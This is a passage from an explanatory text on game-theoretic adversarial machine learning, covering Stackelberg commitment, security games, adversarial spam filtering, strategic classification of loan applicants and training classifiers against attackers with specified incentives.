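The outer minimum is the defender's choice of commitment, and the inner minimum is a tie-breaking rule. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, it uses the one that gives the defender the smallest loss. Without this rule there may be no best commitment, even though the rule seems too favorable to the defender.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. To see why, take any Nash equilibrium $(\hat p,\hat q)$. The defender could commit to $\hat p$, and $\hat q$ would still be one of the attacker's best responses. Therefore

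$$v_S \;\le\; \min_{q\in BR(\hat p)} L(\hat p,q) \;\le\; L(\hat p,\hat q) \;\le\; v$$

The last step is the earlier result that the defender loses no more than the worst-case limit $v$ in any Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir also show that the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a shared signal coordinates the two players.

The proof assumes that the defender can commit to a randomised strategy. A developer who releases one fixed network often can't, and in the two-classifier game a defender who can't randomise loses every time.

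A small example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how large the gain can be. Each cell of the table gives the leader's loss, which is 3 minus the leader's payoff in their version, and then the follower's utility.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The leader loses less with row a than with row b, whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play the leader therefore chooses a, the follower chooses c, and the leader loses 2. If the leader commits to b, the follower switches to d and the leader loses only 1. Committing to an even mixture of a and b reduces the loss to $1/2$, because c and d are then equally good for the follower, who breaks the tie in favour of d. In the original units, this commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5.

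*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the benefits of pure and mixed commitment separately. In this game, a pure commitment reduces the leader's loss by 1 and a mixed one reduces it by 1.5. In both cases, the leader has to keep the commitment even though, once the follower has chosen d, the leader would do better by always playing a. A follower who expected the leader to do that would have chosen c.

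### Committing in the two-classifier game

Suppose again that a successful B is worth 1 to the attacker and a successful C is worth $w$, but that the attacker now sees $p$, the probability of $F_B$, before choosing. It uses B if $1-p > wp$ and C if $1-p < wp$. For $w = 1/2$, the results are:

| Probability of $F_B$ ($p$) | Attacker's utility from B | Attacker's utility from C | Attack used | Defender's loss |
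|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | B | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | B | 0.40 |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 | B | 0.34 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | B or C | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 | C | 0.68 |

As $p$ rises, the defender gets better at stopping the attack that the attacker prefers, until the attacker changes its preference and the loss doubles. With the favourable tie-breaking rule, the best commitment is exactly at the switch:

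$$p = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad v_S = \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Without that rule, the defender could get as close to $1/3$ as it liked but never reach it, so no commitment would be best.

The value of $p$ is the same as in the Nash equilibrium, but the loss is $1/3$ instead of $1/2$. In simultaneous play, the attacker had to use B and C equally often to keep the defender willing to randomise. A committed defender needs no such incentive, so the attacker can use B every time. The less the attacker cares about C, the more the defender gains. At $w = 1/4$ the loss falls to $1/5$. At $w = 1$ the players are strictly opposed and the defender gains nothing by committing.

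### Why alternating training can miss this gain

In ordinary adversarial training, the defender updates the model against the latest attack as if that attack would stay the same. Suppose a developer does this in the two-classifier game, starting at $p = 0.66$ and changing $p$ by 0.02 at a time. The attacker uses B, so the developer raises $p$ to 0.68. The attacker then uses C, so the developer lowers $p$ back to 0.66. The loss alternates between 0.34 and 0.68 and averages 0.51. A developer who stayed at 0.66 would have lost 0.34 every time.

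Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attack as fixed when the attacker is maximising the defender's loss, but here the attacker is maximising something else. To find the best commitment, the defender therefore has to work out how the attack will change with the model. Researchers who train classifiers this way call the problem a Stackelberg prediction game.

### How much depends on the tie?

At $p = 2/3$ the attacker is indifferent, and the defender loses twice as much if the attacker picks C. This is typical of randomised commitments. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if we fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, the optimal commitment is, with probability 1, unique and either pure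 or unstable. If we draw the follower's payoffs at random too, a pure optimal commitment is also stable with probability 1.

The table shows why. As long as the attacker keeps using the same attack, the defender's loss is linear in $p$, so the defender can nearly always reduce it by changing $p$ a little further, until the defender reaches a pure strategy or the attacker is about to switch attacks. Zero-sum games are an exception, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

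The defender can usually solve the problem by moving slightly away from the tie. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), an earlier report by von Stengel and Zamir, shows that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff, even if the follower breaks every tie against it. In the two-classifier game, $p = 0.66$ gives a loss of 0.34 regardless of the tie-breaking rule.

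However, this assumes that the attacker notices tiny differences. Suppose it learns by trying each attack 100 times and then uses whichever did better on average. At $p = 0.66$, B is better by only 0.01, so the attacker would choose C by chance about 42% of the time, and the defender's expected loss would be about 0.48. At $p = 0.6$, B is better by 0.10, so the attacker would choose C only about 3% of the time, and the loss would be about 0.41. Against an attacker who makes mistakes, the defender does better by staying well away from the tie. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods for the same reason, but warn that these methods don't scale to large games.

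### Security games

Much of the theory of commitment by a defender comes from security games. The attacker picks one target from a list, and the defender has a limited number of patrols or other resources for guarding targets. The defender's strategy determines the coverage $c_t$ of each target $t$, which is the probability that the defender guards it. If $\ell_t^{g}$ and $\ell_t^{u}$ are the defender's losses from an attack on $t$ when it is guarded and unguarded, the expected loss is

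$$c_t\,\ell_t^{g} + (1-c_t)\,\ell_t^{u}$$

The attacker's expected utility has the same form, with its own two numbers. Guarding a target must lower both the defender's loss and the attacker's utility from an attack there, but the payoffs need not sum to zero. The two-classifier game is a security game if the two attacks are the targets, $F_B$ guards B and $F_C$ guards C. The game with a human checker is not a security game, because using the checker gives the defender a loss of 0.9 whichever attack it stops.

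Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in every security game with a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best achievable utility. This explains why the defender in the two-classifier game kept the attacker's utility low even though that was not its goal.

Their proof converts the game into a zero-sum one. Suppose guarding target $t$ reduces the defender's loss by $D_t$ and the attacker's utility by $A_t$. If the attacker chooses $t$ with probability $a_t$, changing the coverage from $c'$ to $c$ saves the defender

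$$\sum_t a_t\,(c_t - c'_t)\,D_t$$

Now suppose the defender's loss is replaced with the attacker's utility, which makes the game zero-sum. Guarding $t$ then saves the defender $A_t$. If the attacker's probabilities are also changed in proportion to $a_t D_t/A_t$, the $A_t$ cancels, so the savings are the same as before up to a constant factor and the defender has the same best responses. The attacker still uses the same targets, and they are all still best responses because its utility hasn't changed. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and in the zero-sum game these strategies minimise the attacker's best utility.

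The equilibria are therefore interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game. The attacker's utility is the same in all of them, although the defender's loss may vary.

The conversion works even for the earlier three-target game, which is not strategically zero-sum. In that game, catching the attacker reduces the defender's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target. The table gives the expected reduction in loss for each attack.

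| Coverage of the three targets | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Attack on target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |

In simultaneous play, the defender covers the targets equally, which limits the attacker's utility. The attacker chooses the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the defender's average reduction is 6/11. The unequal coverage would have guaranteed the defender the same reduction. A defender who commits first can do better by guarding target 3 slightly less than the other two. The attacker then chooses target 3, where a capture is worth most to the defender, and the expected reduction is almost 1.

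### Guarding several targets together

The defender in these examples can guard each target separately. US air marshals can't, because they fly round trips, so a marshal who guards the outward flight also guards the return. Korzhyk and colleagues call a set of targets that one resource can guard together a schedule. Their condition is that every subset of a permitted schedule is also permitted, so the defender can always choose to guard fewer targets.

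When this condition holds and the attacker makes one attack, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. Suppose a commitment left the attacker with more utility than the minimum the defender could hold it to. The defender could then raise coverage on all the attacker's favourite targets, trimming the increases so that those targets stayed equally attractive and remained the favourites. The attacker would choose from the same targets as before, but each would be better guarded, so the original commitment wasn't optimal. The proof needs the condition on schedules to make this trimming possible.

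A developer or police force in such a game doesn't have to know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a larger game in which the attacker sees the defender's probabilities only some of the time. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium strategy in the larger game, however likely the attacker is to see the probabilities. At Los Angeles airport, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy because each checkpoint or dog patrol guards a single target.

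Without the condition, the two strategies can be far apart. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single patrol guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Subtracting the defender's payoffs from 10 gives these losses:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss, guarded | 0 | 12 |
| Defender's loss, unguarded | 1 | 13 |
| Attacker's utility, guarded | 2 | 3 |
| Attacker's utility, unguarded | 5 | 4 |

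Targets 3 and 4 are never worth more than 1 to the attacker, so in simultaneous play the defender always guards the first pair. The attacker then attacks target 2, and the defender loses 12. If the defender instead commits to guarding the first pair only half the time, targets 1 and 2 are equally attractive to the attacker, who chooses target 1 under the tie-breaking rule, and the defender loses $1/2$. If the defender guarded the first pair more often than that, the attacker would switch to target 2, which does more damage.

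Schedules can also stop the defender from breaking a tie in its own favour. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and one patrol where the defender's loss at the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is $1/3$. This holds if the attacker chooses target 2, but no small change to the patrol probabilities makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice. With a strategy close to the equilibrium one, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee is about $2/3$, while a quite different strategy guarantees about $1/2$.

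This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result, which holds for almost all games but not every one. Security games can be exceptions because two schedules that guard the same target give identical payoffs when the attacker chooses it, and payoffs drawn at random would almost never match. Guo and colleagues propose choosing the commitment by the loss that the defender can actually secure with small changes, and show that finding this commitment is no harder in principle than finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

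Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often their result fails when schedules don't meet the condition. For each combination of settings, they generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets and schedules of up to three targets. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as they added schedules. This suggests that whether the attacker can watch rarely matters in these games, but it doesn't address the problem Guo and colleagues found, because the experiments assumed favourable tie-breaking.

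### Attackers who hit several targets at once

The agreement between the two strategies breaks down much more often when the attacker can hit two or three targets at once, even if the defender can guard targets individually. Korzhyk and colleagues found many such games across a wide range of settings. They explain the failure with an example in which the defender can guard one of three targets and the attacker can hit two:

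| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss, guarded | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's loss, unguarded | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker's utility, guarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's utility, unguarded | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 does great harm whether or not the defender guards it. In simultaneous play, guarding it can't influence the attacker and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender divides its coverage between targets 2 and 3. The attacker always hits target 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. A defender who commits first can use its coverage to deter the attacker. If it covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, target 1 is no more attractive than the others. The attacker then hits targets 2 and 3 under the tie-breaking rule, and the defender loses 5.

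The defender now has to judge whether the attacker is watching. In this game, wrongly assuming that it is watching does much less harm than wrongly assuming that it isn't. If the defender uses the deterrent but the attacker can't see it and plays its Nash strategy, the loss is about 12.8, only slightly more than 12.5. If the defender doesn't use the deterrent against an attacker who is watching, it misses a chance to reduce its loss by 7.5. In other games, the first mistake could be the worse one. Finding the best commitment is also harder with several attacks, and Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) prove in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that the problem is then NP-hard.

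If each input to a classifier is a target, the attacker in standard adversarial training doesn't choose between targets, because it alters every picture. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the Stackelberg strategy is again always a Nash strategy when the attacker can hit every target. The defender can't deter an attack on one picture by making another more attractive, so it gains from commitment only if it can influence which change the attacker makes, as with B and C. Deterrence can work when attackers have to choose their inputs, for example because a fraudster can open only a few accounts. It may then be worth protecting an input even if this barely reduces the damage from an attack there, as long as it makes the attacker go elsewhere.

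The theorems about security games don't directly apply to this case. A developer can't assign coverage to one input at a time, because every input passes through the same parameters. An update that protects one group of pictures may also protect or expose others, and the developer may be unable to keep only part of the effect. So there is little reason to expect the condition on schedules to hold.

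A public model also has many attackers, and von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The basic advantage of commitment still holds if the attackers don't affect one another and the defender's total loss is the sum of its losses to each attacker, because the defender can commit to its Nash strategy and each attacker's equilibrium response remains a best response. That argument no longer applies if attackers share working attacks or compete for the same victims.

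## How are attackers with their own gains and costs modelled?

A defender who moves first has to predict how the attacker will respond, which requires a model of the attacker's gains and costs. Adversarial training uses a crude cost model in which changes inside the attack set cost nothing and changes outside it are impossible. Researchers who work on spam, fraud and loan applications instead assign a cost to every change. If an attacker gains $g$ from a success and each unit of change costs $c$, the attacker never makes a change larger than $g/c$, so the costs themselves determine an attack set. They also give the attacker a reason to leave an input alone when changing it would bring no benefit.

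### Spammers who pay for each word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model of this kind. The defender runs a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its words' scores add up to more than a threshold. The spammer gains 20 from every spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each word added to a message. Legitimate senders do not change their messages.

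The game has three moves:

1. The developer trains a filter on mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. The spammer, who knows this filter and thinks the developer expects no attack, finds the cheapest changes that would get each message through. The spammer makes them if they cost less than 20.
3. The developer, who knows how the spammer reasons, builds a new filter for the altered mail.

Suppose a spam message scores 6 above the threshold, and the three most innocent-looking words would lower its score by 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8. Adding all three gets the message through at a cost of 3, so the spammer makes a net gain of 17. If the message instead scores 100 above the threshold and no word lowers the score by more than 3, the spammer would need at least 34 words. That costs more than the message is worth, so the spammer sends it unaltered and the filter blocks it.

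The new filter judges a message by adding up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into that message. It lets through a message that looks like obvious spam if the spammer could easily have disguised it, because a sensible spammer would have done so.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Subtracting their payoffs from 1 gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 2 for a missed spam message and 11 for a blocked legitimate one. The last column averages these losses over all the mail.

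| Spammer's method | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | Ordinary | 94 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Adds words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Adds words | New | 93 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Swaps in synonyms | New | 164 | 1 | 0.12 |

When the spammer added words, the new filter did slightly better than the ordinary filter did without any attack, because it no longer blocked legitimate messages that looked like undisguised spam. A strictly opposed attacker could prevent this improvement by not adding words.

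The same reasoning makes the new filter fragile. A careless spammer would get obvious, undisguised spam past it, because its formula assigns such messages zero probability of being spam. The low loss in the table is a prediction for one kind of spammer, not a limit on the loss that any spammer could cause.

The game can continue past the third move, since the spammer can respond to the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds in which the spammer added words, and the two sides never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became common in spam in the next, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as the loss did in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues.

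Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if every change either costs 1 or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message. With only ten words, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible messages and $2^{1024}$ possible filters.

### Filters and senders that move at the same time

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, make the equilibrium easier to compute by giving both players smooth choices. The developer chooses the weights $w$ of a linear filter, which blocks a message $x$ if $w^\top x$ is positive. A single player stands for all senders, honest and dishonest, and turns each training message $x_i$ into an altered message $x_i'$. In their Nash logistic regression, with $n$ equally important messages, the developer minimises

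$$\frac1n\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i'}\big) + \frac{\rho_d}{2}\|w\|^2$$

and the sender minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{\,w^\top x_i'}\big) + \frac{\rho_a}{2n}\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2$$

The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The first term of the sender's cost rises when the filter blocks a message, whatever its label. For legitimate mail, this term is the same as the developer's because both sides want the message delivered, but for spam they want opposite outcomes. The developer's second term penalises large weights, and the sender's penalises large alterations, with $\rho_a$ setting the strength of the sender's penalty.

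The players choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. As the game with the human checker showed, a defender can lose more than $v$ if the two players have different equilibria in mind, so Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions under which there is only one. An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and both players choose from bounded convex sets. To make it unique, they add three conditions:

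- The two players' losses must curve equally at every score.
- The penalties must be large enough. For the formulas above, $\rho_d\,\rho_a \ge 1$ is sufficient.
- Either both players must give each message the same importance, or the cost of altering one message must not depend on how the sender alters the others.

Under the second condition, the developer must keep the weights smaller when the attacker's penalty for altering messages is low. If $\rho_a$ is 8, a $\rho_d$ of $1/8$ is enough, but if $\rho_a$ is $1/2$, $\rho_d$ must be at least 2. These conditions replace a 2009 theorem by two of the three researchers. Kanzow found a mistake in the proof of that theorem.

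In tests on real email, Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from random starting points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the condition on penalties held, and even when the product was up to 4 times smaller than required. When it was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. So the condition is stricter than necessary, but a developer can't ignore it.

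### Filters that senders can probe

Spammers can often send test messages to a filter before starting a campaign. For this case, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the developer commit to $w$ first. If $D(w,x')$ is the developer's loss and $A(w,x')$ the sender's cost, the developer solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_w\;\max_{x'}\; D(w,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in\arg\min_{x''} A(w,x'')$$

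The lower-level problem is to find the sender's best responses to $w$, and the upper-level problem is to choose $w$ given those responses. Taking the maximum breaks ties against the developer, unlike in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the paper's main theorem, all the sender's best responses have the same effect on the filter, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

Two-level problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer remove the lower level, which is the sender's problem, by solving it in advance. If the sender's loss is convex and smooth, and the sender can move a message any distance, the best response shifts each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weight vector, and one equation gives the size of the shift. Putting this equation into the developer's problem leaves an ordinary optimisation problem, but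 it isn't convex, so standard software finds only a local optimum.

The solution is simplest if the sender's loss is just the score $w^\top x'$. The sender then lowers every message's score by $\|w\|^2/\rho_a$. With $\rho_a = 8$ and $\|w\|^2 = 4$, every score falls by 0.5. If the developer doubles the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail more widely, the original scores double, but the sender's shift grows fourfold, to 2. A developer who trains against last week's messages would wrongly treat the shift as fixed.

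If the sender has the logistic loss instead, messages that already look innocent hardly change, even though nothing in the model specifies which senders are honest. With $\rho_a = 4$, senders made about 32 changes to the average spam message but only 3 to the average legitimate one. With $\rho_a = 64$, they made about 16 changes per spam message and almost none to legitimate mail.

Brückner and Scheffer then tested filters on four collections of real mail, each with 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They trained each filter on 400 early messages, repeated this 20 times with different samples, and tested the filters on later mail in date order. The spam came from real spammers who had changed their methods over time. The table shows the number of periods in which one filter did significantly better than another, on a measure that combines catching spam with not blocking legitimate mail. Invar-SVM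 is an older worst-case method.

| Filter (wins–losses) | Against logistic regression | Against Invar-SVM | Against worst-case Stackelberg | Against Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic sender | 57–5 | 30–18 | 48–9 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear sender | 48–6 | 23–20 | 46–17 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case sender | 29–0 | 10–39 | – | 2–57 |
| Nash | 72–0 | 40–6 | 57–2 | – |

Filters that assumed a strictly opposed sender did better than those that ignored the sender, but filters that modelled the sender's own interests usually did better than both. The worst-case assumption may not be the only reason the worst-case Stackelberg filter did poorly, since Invar-SVM made a worst-case assumption too and easily beat it. The logistic Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed similarly, so there is little reason to think that it matters which side moves first.

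The advantage also depended on how much the mail had changed. On a collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think this was because the later mail was too similar to the training mail. The advantage shrank as the number of training messages grew. The game-based filters also took far longer to train than the ordinary ones.

### People who want a favourable decision

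In strategic classification, people change their own features, at a cost, to get a better result from a classifier. Ehrenberg and colleagues cite Hardt and colleagues (2016) for this setting and give loans, hiring, college admissions and welfare benefits as typical applications. Everyone wants a "yes", so unqualified people work against the classifier, while qualified people want the same decision as the person who runs it.

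The simplest case is a bank that lends to anyone whose score is at least $t$. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more would repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by a point costs $1/2$ without making repayment any likelier. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 points if that gets them the loan, so the bank lends to everyone with a true score of at least $t-2$. The last column shows the outcome if a strictly opposed attacker could move every applicant's score by up to 2 points in either direction.

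| Threshold $t$ | Lowest true score that gets a loan | Bank's error rate | Error rate with a strictly opposed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 6 | 10% | 50% |

The best threshold for the bank to commit to is $t = 7$. This is 2 points more than it needs, and exactly the applicants it should accept make the effort to reach it. Worst-case error alone can't identify this threshold, because it is 40% for every threshold from 3 to 7. If the bank knows what applicants want, it can choose the best of these thresholds and keep the same worst-case limit.

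A bank that retrains on last year's scores does worse. At $t = 5$, applicants with true scores between 3 and 5 all apply with a score of exactly 5. None of them would repay, so the bank raises the threshold slightly the next year. Unqualified applicants and a few qualified ones then raise their scores to the new threshold, and the bank raises it again. The threshold stops rising at 6, where half of those who raised their scores would repay, so excluding them all no longer reduces the errors. The bank is left with an error rate of 10% because it never works out how applicants would respond to a threshold of 7.

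The bank's perfect result at $t = 7$ puts a burden on some qualified applicants that its loss doesn't count. Those with true scores between 5 and 7, a fifth of all applicants, have to raise their scores by an average of 1 point, which uses up half of what the loan is worth to them.

Incentives can also be more or less hostile than in this example. If people who couldn't repay didn't want a loan, everyone's interests would match the bank's, and any threshold from 5 to 7 would give no errors. If unqualified people wanted a loan and qualified people wanted a refusal, the bank would face the strictly opposed attacker in the table and could do no better than a 40% error rate. Ehrenberg and colleagues list Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) among work on a more general setting, in which any user may act against the classifier but there are only two possible labels.

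### When is defending not worth it?

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs, so a defender who is rarely attacked may prefer an ordinary network. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model this choice as a game. The defender chooses an ordinary or a robust network, and at the same time the attacker, who controls at most a share $r_{\max}$ of the inputs, chooses whether to attack.

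For each input, the attacker pays $O$ to attack, gains $R_+$ from a success and loses $R_-$ from a failure. Attacking pays if the success rate is higher than

$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

If an attack costs 1, success earns 20 and failure brings no penalty, then $\mu$ is 5%. Samsinger and colleagues think $\mu$ is usually close to 0, because attacks are cheap and attackers rarely face punishment. A rational attacker would then always attack.

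The defender compares error rates. Suppose the ordinary network gets 5% of untouched inputs and 95% of attacked ones wrong, and the robust network gets 13% and 55% wrong. If a share $\rho$ of all inputs are attacks, the error rates are $5\%+90\%\,\rho$ and $13\%+42\%\,\rho$. They are equal at $\rho = 1/6$, and below that the ordinary network is better. In general, if robustness adds $a$ to the error rate on untouched inputs and removes $b$ from the error rate on attacked ones, the defender should not use the robust network when

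$$r_{\max} \le \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Samsinger and colleagues calculate a limit of about 17% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and about 10% for another set. They suggest that the real share of attacks may be as low as 1%. At 1%, the ordinary network in the example gets 5.9% of inputs wrong and the robust one 13.4%.

If $\mu$ lies between the attack's success rates against the two networks, and $r_{\max}$ is above the limit, the only equilibrium is mixed. With $\mu = 75\%$ in the example, the defender uses each network half the time, which makes attacking and not attacking equally good for the attacker. Attacks make up $1/6$ of all inputs. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because a small change by either side gives the other a reason to stop randomising.

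Their rule for not defending depends on the share of inputs the attacker controls, not really on the attacker's aims. A defender who assumed that a strictly opposed attacker controlled 1% of the inputs would also choose the ordinary network. Standard adversarial training sets the share at 100%.

The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on an untouched input, the limit in the example falls from 17% to about 2%. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.2%, and the defender should use the robust network even if only 1% of inputs are attacked.

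### Unknown costs and more complicated classifiers

All these calculations require the defender to know the attacker's gains and costs. If the bank's applicants can raise their scores by 3 points instead of 2, a threshold of 7 gives an error rate of 10% instead of 0. Dalvi and colleagues accept that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice but think that each side can usually make a rough guess.

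Experiments by Brückner and colleagues suggest that even a rough guess at $\rho_a$, the sender's penalty for altering messages, can be hard to make. They tried to choose it by training on the oldest mail and testing on slightly newer mail. The value made almost no difference in that test, although the sender's and developer's penalties had a much stronger effect on later mail. So a developer can't find the right value from past mail alone, because the spammers have not yet made the changes that would reveal it. Brückner and colleagues had more success choosing the developer's own penalty, $\rho_d$.

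The attacker may also lack information. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly unrealistic, and study attackers who have to reverse-engineer it. A defender who overestimates what the attacker knows may predict the wrong attack. This matters most for a filter that, like Dalvi and colleagues', lets undisguised spam through.

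Defenders can deal with uncertainty by learning from attacks as they arrive. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) describes the defender's equilibrium classifiers with a formula that stays manageable when there are many features. A defender who gets feedback after each decision can then update the classifier with very little regret. The paper illustrates these results with a game built from real credit card data. Fraud detection suits this approach because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, while defenders in some other applications may never find out which attacks succeeded.

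The classifiers in these models are also much simpler than modern networks. Brückner and Scheffer's solution relies on a formula for the sender's best response, which for a linear filter is a shift in a single direction. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that most work on strategic classification also uses linear classifiers and numerical features such as income. They extend it to deep networks and images by replacing the exact best response with the kind of gradient search that adversarial training uses.

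## Does training against the attacker's incentives beat training for the worst case?

A marketplace that knows its sellers want higher grades can account for this when it trains its network. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this method strategic training. It resembles adversarial training, but the simulated attacker pursues a specified goal instead of trying to cause any mistake.

A simulated attacker with the wrong aim can make training useless as well as overcautious. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example with two players who are not strictly opposed. If the developer rewards the adversary only for lowering the other player's payoff, the adversary always picks the same action, which gives the other player $-1$ whatever that player does. No response helps, so the other player learns nothing. The paper calls this self-sabotage. Attack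 D in the game with the human checker, which made the picture too dark for anyone to buy the item, works the same way.

### The utility matrix

Ehrenberg and colleagues put the attacker's utilities $u(y,y')$, each between 0 and 1, in a table with a row for each correct label $y$ and a column for each output $y'$. For the marketplace, the tables for a seller and for a strictly opposed attacker could look like this:

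| Correct grade | Seller: low | Seller: medium | Seller: high | Opposed: low | Opposed: medium | Opposed: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $f(x)$ is the label that the network gives to picture $x$, and $S$ is the attack set, the strategic attack is

$$\delta_u \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\; u\big(y,\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

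If the correct label is worth nothing to the attacker, the size of the positive entries affects which mistake the attacker prefers but not the error rate. An attacker who can reach at least one useful label will do so, and every useful label is a mistake.

An attacker that can't reach a useful label is indifferent between all the permitted changes, and some of them may cause mistakes that don't benefit it. It is natural to assume that this attacker leaves the picture unchanged. Ehrenberg and colleagues define an attacker whose table contains only zeros as behaving this way.

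### Training against a set of possible attackers

A defender who isn't sure of the attacker's utility can list the possibilities in an incentive uncertainty set $U$ and train against the worst of them:

$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,f(x+\delta_u))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. A defender who assigns probabilities to the different utilities can replace the maximum with an average.

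Suppose $U$ contains every table with entries between 0 and 1. The strictly opposed attacker is then the worst member, because it takes any mistake it can find, and the formula becomes the usual objective of adversarial training. At the other extreme, if $U$ contains only the table of zeros, the attacker never changes anything and the formula describes ordinary training. Let $v_{\text{clean}}$, $v_U$ and $v$ be the lowest error rates that a network can achieve against no attacker, the worst attacker in $U$, and a strictly opposed attacker. Then

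$$v_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; v_U \;\le\; v$$

The first inequality requires that attackers gain nothing from the correct label. Without this condition, an attack could reduce the error rate. For example, if the network misgrades a high-quality item as medium, the seller would want to correct the mistake.

Like $v$, $v_U$ is an upper bound on the defender's error rate. A network that achieves it has an error rate of at most $v_U$ against every attacker in $U$. Against an attacker outside $U$, the only bound is the network's error rate against a strictly opposed attacker. That rate can be higher than $v$, because the defender trained the network for a different objective.

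One utility can sometimes represent a whole set. If every entry of $u^*$ is at least as large as the matching entry of $u$, then whenever an attacker with utility $u$ can reach a useful mistake, an attacker with utility $u^*$ can too. Protection against $u^*$ is therefore also protection against $u$. The entries in the seller's table above are at least as large as those of any attacker who wants only to raise grades, so the marketplace can train against that one table.

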